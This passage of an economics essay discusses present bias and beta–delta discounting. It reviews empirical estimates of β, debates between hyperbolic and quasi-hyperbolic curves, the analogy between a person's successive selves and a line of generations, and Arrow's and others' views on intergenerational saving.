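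Even a little impatience over short delays is evidence against ordinary discounting. Someone who cares 1% less about tomorrow than about today, and discounts every later day at the same rate, would give a day one year away less than 3% of today's weight. Hardly anyone is that impatient, so the daily rate must fall as the delay grows.

### How large is β?

The most recent broad estimate comes from Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), who pooled 86 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*. For money, they estimate β at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting. For other rewards, the estimate is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). The estimate for unpleasant effort falls between those for money and real consumption.

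Experiments with money are a poor guide to impatience. Someone who can borrow and save at 5% should prefer $110 in a year to $100 today, however impatient they are, because they can borrow against the later payment and spend more than $100 now. β discounts future well-being, and people need not spend a payment when they receive it. Choices about when to do a tedious task or eat a snack are closer to what the formula describes.

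Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019) had earlier found the same gap in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, which collected 220 estimates from experiments in which people divided money or effort between an earlier and a later date at various rates of exchange. β averaged about 0.98 for money and 0.88 for effort. Three corrections for selective reporting changed the effort figure to 0.99, 0.93 and 0.90, the first of which implies almost no present bias.

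Household accounts point to a much lower β. Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, used American survey data from 1995 to 2013 on households with a credit card, headed by someone who had finished high school but not college. Half or more of these households carried card debt at every age from 21 to 60. Yet those in their fifties who carried such debt had net wealth of 4.65 times average income for their age. The researchers simulated whole working lives, with uncertain wages, retirement and both kinds of asset, and looked for the preferences that best reproduced the debts and the wealth together. They obtained a β of 0.53, with a standard error of 0.11, and a δ of 0.99. (The abstract of another version of the study by Laibson and colleagues, which appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2026, gives 0.50.)

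This result depends on the cost of borrowing. The researchers assumed a real interest rate of 11% on card debt and 5% on illiquid assets. At those rates, a model with ordinary discounting can match people's wealth or their debts, but not both. If card debt costs only about 6%, holding both wealth and card debt is no longer puzzling, and the estimated β is close to 1.

The experimental and household figures also measure bias over different lengths of time. The life-cycle model uses yearly periods, while many experiments compare today with a few weeks later. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that a small bias in each of thirty daily decisions can look like a very large one in a model with monthly periods. A β of 0.53 in yearly data is therefore compatible with a higher β from day to day. There is good evidence for some present bias where effort or consumption is at stake, but no single value of β suits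 every use of the formula.

### Was the formula chosen for convenience?

Laibson had drawn on Ainslie's work on hyperbolic discounting, but Ainslie thinks economists chose the wrong curve. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012), he objected that they adopted beta–delta discounting to keep their mathematics tractable rather than to fit experience.

Some of his evidence comes from choices with no immediate payment. Many people preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years, but no longer chose the $50 when both payments were delayed by another three years. Beta–delta discounting with yearly periods cannot produce this switch. Because all four payments are in the future, β reduces them equally, and both choices depend only on whether 50 exceeds 100δ². A hyperbola can produce the switch. With *k* at 1.5 a year, the first pair is worth $20 and about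 $18, and the second about $7 and $10. However, these choices are over money, so they have the weakness already described.

Ainslie also uses the hyperbola to explain willpower. He thinks people resist temptation by treating today's choice as a precedent for a whole series of choices. Because the hyperbola flattens at long delays, the later rewards in the series still add noticeably to the total. He compared a hyperbola and an exponential curve that both value a reward of 10 at 1 when it is ten periods away. Four such rewards, arriving after 10, 20, 30 and 40 periods, are together worth 2.15 on the hyperbola but only 1.11 on the exponential curve. In an experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, students were more likely to wait for larger sums when they made five choices at once than when they made them one by one. The same happened with slices of pizza, and Ainslie and John Monterosso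 found a similar effect in rats choosing between amounts of sugar water.

These experiments count against beta–delta discounting only if δ is well below 1, as in Ainslie's comparison, where it is 0.794. If β is ½ and δ is 1, someone offered a single choice between 6 now and 10 next period takes the 6, because the 10 is worth only 5 to them now. In a series of five such choices made together, the smaller rewards are worth 6 + 12 = 18 and the larger ones 25, so the person waits. Ainslie accepts that the formula can produce this effect in someone who is already patient about the long run. He objects that it assumes this patience, when people have to learn it.

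O'Donoghue and Rabin agree that tractability was a large part of the formula's appeal, and they do not regard the formula as literally correct. They defend it because most of the departure from ordinary discounting concerns the immediate present, which β captures. They cite experiments in which even the earliest reward is delayed. These show little sign of a departure from ordinary discounting, as the beta–delta formula predicts and a hyperbola does not. Ainslie's reversals over several years favour a hyperbola, and O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that few studies have compared the two curves directly.

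## Is a person over time like a line of generations?

Laibson's model treats a person at different dates as a series of players, just as the 1968 game treats a family's generations. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an everyday example from his boyhood, when he dreamed of Antarctic exploration and tried to harden himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. A warm boy made that decision every evening, and a cold boy woke in the night, cursed him and resolved to restore the blanket, but at the next bedtime the warm boy decided again. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), Schelling argued that people cope with their own later behaviour much as they would manage someone else's, though he said the two tasks were not identical. For example, they tie on mittens to stop themselves scratching in their sleep, as a parent would do for a child.

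The social theorist Jon Elster had discussed such devices in his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). *Weakness of Will and the Free-Rider Problem* (Elster, 1985) compares a problem within one person with a problem within groups. Elster wrote that the study of economic relations inside a person was "still at the programmatic stage", though Schelling, Ainslie and the philosopher Derek Parfit were working on related questions. His second note cites Phelps and Pollak's paper, along with a 1978 article by John Ferejohn and Talbot Page on choice over time.

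### Weakness of will as free riding

A free rider enjoys what a group produces without helping to produce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, members of a group may be tempted to do this when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member would probably lose more by contributing than they would gain, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do.

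The exercise example shows how far this fits a single person. Exercise lowers well-being by 6 units on the day and raises it by 8 later, and the person's β is ½ and δ is 1. Suppose the person can exercise on each of ten days. To the first day's self, exercise is worth −2 today and 1 on each later day. Exercising on all ten days is worth 7, never exercising is worth 0, and exercising on only the last nine days is worth 9. The first self wants the others to exercise but would rather not exercise itself. The first two conditions hold, because this self gets most of its benefit from exercise on other days and counts its own exercise as a loss of 6 and a gain of only 4.

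The condition about influence is much less secure. One person who stops contributing to a large public fund will hardly change what strangers give, but tomorrow's self remembers what today's self did. Suppose the first self thinks that skipping today might make all nine later selves give up, and that otherwise they will exercise. It should then exercise if the chance of a collapse is more than two in nine. Ainslie and Monterosso proposed that willpower itself arises from a relationship of this kind, close to a prisoner's dilemma, among a person's successive states of motivation. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate.)

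In his notes, Elster gives two reasons for caution about repeated cooperation. The first is backward reasoning from a known last game, which applies to the ten days of exercise but less strongly to a life whose end is uncertain. The second is that he thought the known conditions for conditional cooperation among many players made it unlikely to come about "except by accident".

The comparison with a group also fails because partiality towards oneself need not cause disagreement between successive players. Two neighbours who each count the other's well-being at half their own disagree about who should make an effort, but successive players who each count the next one's at half their own still agree, provided β is 1. Neighbours can also repay each other, while the self on day ten can do nothing for the nine who exercised before it.

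Players who see themselves as members of a team may avoid the problem entirely. Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, treats weakness of will as a conflict between short-lived agents who can still ask what they should do together. Team reasoning is easier to imagine for selves than for generations, because today's self can remember making yesterday's plan, while a child had no part in making its parent's plan.

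### Whose view sets the standard?

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas once he hears the Sirens. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Economists face the same question when they judge whether forced saving makes people better off. They can use the long-run view, which sets β to 1, or the view of each player at the time of choosing, which keeps β below 1.

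A change can be an improvement by one standard and a loss by the other. In the earlier example, a law that raised everyone's saving from a third to a half would leave the founder worse off in its own view, but would raise the founder's utility from −0.811 to −0.575 by the long-run standard. A rise to 0.4 would be an improvement by both standards.

Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, argues that economists cannot settle such conflicts by measuring utility and must make a value judgement. He sides with the long-run self. Following the philosopher Richard Holton, he distinguishes intentions from desires. He holds that intentions show what people really want and that acting on them protects people's autonomy.

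Schelling was less sure. A drinker who turns vicious and regrets it for days seems to have one self that deserves support. But Schelling found it harder to side with the planner in people who starve themselves to look like film stars and occasionally give in and eat a good meal in company. Ostapiuk quotes a later example of his, in which Captain Ahab's crew hold him down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab is glad afterwards, but by then he is no longer in pain. Schelling concluded that he did not know whether saving Ahab's life was worth the hour of agony.

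The same doubt applies to the long-run view in the saving game. Earlier and later players hold it because they do not make the present sacrifice. Elster touched on the difficulty in another note, where he said that his argument relied on a comparison but that he had not asked who would make it. He called this perhaps the main gap in the argument. Neither a person nor a family has anyone outside the sequence of selves or generations who could make the comparison.

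The long-run standard is nevertheless more plausible for one person than for a family. Someone who saves at thirty will usually be alive to spend the money at seventy, and may have intended at twenty-five to save it. If the founder of a family consumes less for the sake of great-grandchildren, other people get the benefit and nobody compensates the founder. Ostapiuk's appeal to intentions also has no clear counterpart between generations, since a child who spends an inheritance is not breaking their own resolution.

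In *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice*, Jamison and Wegener argue for a closer likeness. They propose that people regard their future selves as truly separate people, and they cite studies in which imagining one's own future involved brain systems similar to those used for thinking about other minds. These findings bear on how people picture the future, but they do not show that a future self has claims of its own, as another person does.

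The game suits selves less well than generations in one respect, because a generation has a natural length, while a self could last an hour or a year. Sáez-Martí and Weibull complain in *Discounting and Future Selves* (2002) that the beta–delta formula gives no rule for changing β when the length of a period changes.

### Mistake, vice or permissible partiality

Economists have long disapproved of discounting later enjoyment, whether through β or δ. Arrow collected several of their verdicts. Arthur Pigou thought the habit showed that "our telescopic faculty is defective", and Ramsey attributed it to weakness of the imagination, which makes it a mistake. Roy Harrod treated it as a vice, "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion".

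For a single person, the case for calling a low β an error is strongest when the person is naive and wrongly expects to exercise tomorrow. Sophisticated people with the same β predict their own behaviour correctly, so any fault is in what they care about rather than in their beliefs. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, treats prudence as a moral requirement towards one's present and future selves, and on that view people with a low β can wrong their future selves. But calling a low β a vice requires confidence that the person should follow the long-run plan, which Schelling's example of dieters puts in doubt.

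Arrow defended β below 1 between generations as a permissible partiality. He began from the principle that a moral judgement may not favour anyone merely for being who they are, which seems to require equal treatment of all generations. He then used Koopmans's argument to show how much equal treatment would demand. In that argument, one generation can give up some consumption to provide a small benefit to every later generation, for ever. If all generations count equally, the endless series of gains outweighs the loss, however small each gain is. However much the generation has already given up, short of its whole income, it ought to give up more.

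Arrow found this unacceptable. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler had argued in 1982 that people are not always obliged to do what is best from an impersonal point of view. Arrow used this argument to justify letting each generation favour itself while treating all its descendants alike, with β below 1 and δ equal to 1.

Nobody in this account discounts one future generation relative to another, but the outcome looks as if somebody did. If β is ½, δ is 1, θ is 2 and the return is 4 per generation (about 4.7% a year over thirty years), the general equation from the saving game implies that each generation consumes about 58% of its wealth and passes on 42%. The example doesn't use logarithmic utility because, with δ at 1, the formula for the equilibrium share would imply that each generation passes on everything.

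The bracketed term in that equation, which reflects the disagreement between generations, is therefore 1 − ½ × 0.58, or 0.71. Since δ is 1, this is also the effective discount factor, and every generation saves what a perfect altruist with δ at 0.71 would save. This amounts to discounting by about 1.1% a year. Arrow had tentatively put the right rate at about 1% on other grounds, but how close the two figures are depends on the numbers chosen here.

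Arrow stated the general result that, for utility functions of this family, the equilibrium path matches one with ordinary exponential discounting. A country's saving is therefore poor evidence of how its people value distant generations. They may care equally about people one century and two centuries away and still save as if the later ones mattered much less. Each generation could also be better off, by its own standards, if all of them saved somewhat more.

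### Caring about successors' whole welfare

So far, β has measured how much a player cares about its successors' consumption. Sáez-Martí and Weibull argue that a rational, forward-looking person should care about the whole welfare of their future selves, as in Fels and Zeckhauser's fuller kind of altruism, and they work out which weights on welfare produce the beta–delta formula.

Let *w*ₜ be the weight that the founder gives to the whole welfare of the player *t* steps ahead. The child's consumption reaches the founder only through the child's welfare, so *w*₁ = βδ. The grandchild's consumption counts in two ways. It adds directly to the grandchild's welfare, with weight *w*₂, and it adds to the child's welfare, because the child gives it a weight of βδ. The total must equal the βδ² of the original formula:

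*w*₂ + βδ × βδ = βδ², so *w*₂ = β(1 − β)δ²

Each further step works in the same way. Moving one player further along multiplies all the earlier contributions by δ, but the player just before now cares about that consumption too, with weight βδ, and the founder must not count this part again. Each welfare weight is therefore δ − βδ, or δ(1 − β), times the one before, which gives

*w*ₜ = βδᵗ(1 − β)ᵗ⁻¹

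If β is 1, every weight after the first is zero, so a perfectly altruistic founder cares directly about its child's welfare but not about that of later generations. If β is ½, the weights start at 1 for the founder and fall by the same factor at each step, to δ/2, (δ/2)², (δ/2)³ and so on. When δ is also ½, these are the 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64 of the earlier example. If β is below ½, the first fall is steeper than the later ones, so the founder favours itself in this sense too. If β is between ½ and 1, the first fall is gentler, which tilts the weights towards its successors. Estimates for American households of 0.55 for β and 0.96 for δ imply that a person gives next year's whole welfare a weight of about 0.53 and the following year's about 0.23.

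Richard Zeckhauser and Sheldon Fels had found the link in their 1968 draft. Sáez-Martí and Weibull credited them in *Welfare Foundations of Discounting* (2002), an earlier version of their own study, and acknowledged that they had started without knowing of the draft. They also corrected the draft's claim that perfect altruism is incompatible with this kind of concern, since the two are compatible when β is 1.

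These results complicate the moral reading of β. With β at ½ and δ at 1, Arrow's generation gives equal weight to all its descendants' consumption, but its weights on their welfare are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Whether it treats them equally depends on whether one thinks it owes them equal concern for their consumption or for their welfare. A β below 1 also doesn't have to come from selfishness. Galperti and Strulovici, in *Intergenerational Pure Altruism*, show that present bias arises whenever each generation cares directly about the well-being of all later ones, and that the simplest case gives beta–delta discounting. The parent doesn't take into account the grandparent's direct concern for the grandchild, and so does less for the grandchild than the grandparent would like.

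### When generations overlap

In the 1968 game, only one generation is alive at a time, which fits a person's successive selves better than it fits families. In *Future-biased intergenerational altruism*, Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017) let each generation live for two periods, so that the young overlap with their parents. Each person cares about the whole welfare of both their parents and their children, which can push β above 1.

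Suppose people give their parent's welfare and their child's welfare a weight of 0.4 each. By Gonzalez and colleagues' formulas, a young person then gives an old parent's consumption half the weight of their own. But they give their own consumption in old age twice the weight of their child's consumption in that period, when the child will be young. So they want the old to receive more in the next period than they are willing to give the old now.

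A government that represents the living shows the same reversal. If it gives young and old equal weight and utility is logarithmic, its weights on total consumption in successive periods are 1, 3/4, 3/8 and so on, so β is 1.5 and δ is 0.5. It weights the next two periods 2 to 1, while the next government will weight them 4 to 3. Each government therefore expects its successor to save too much, the opposite of the problem in the 1968 game.

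Gonzalez and colleagues use this to explain state pensions that tax the young to pay the old. If a government cannot fix future payments to the old and θ is above 1, it invests more to make its successor richer. Growth then exceeds what any generation would choose if it could control the future. A pension law secures the payments directly, which weakens this motive to invest. Later governments have reason to keep the law because they face the same problem, even though the slower growth harms future generations.

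In a line of generations that don't overlap, a β of 1.5 would mean that the founder wants the grandchild to be worse off. The welfare formula gives the grandchild a weight of β(1 − β)δ², which is negative when β is above 1. The overlapping generations have a β above 1 without wishing anyone harm, because the young put themselves ahead of parents who are still alive. One person's successive selves never share a period in that way.
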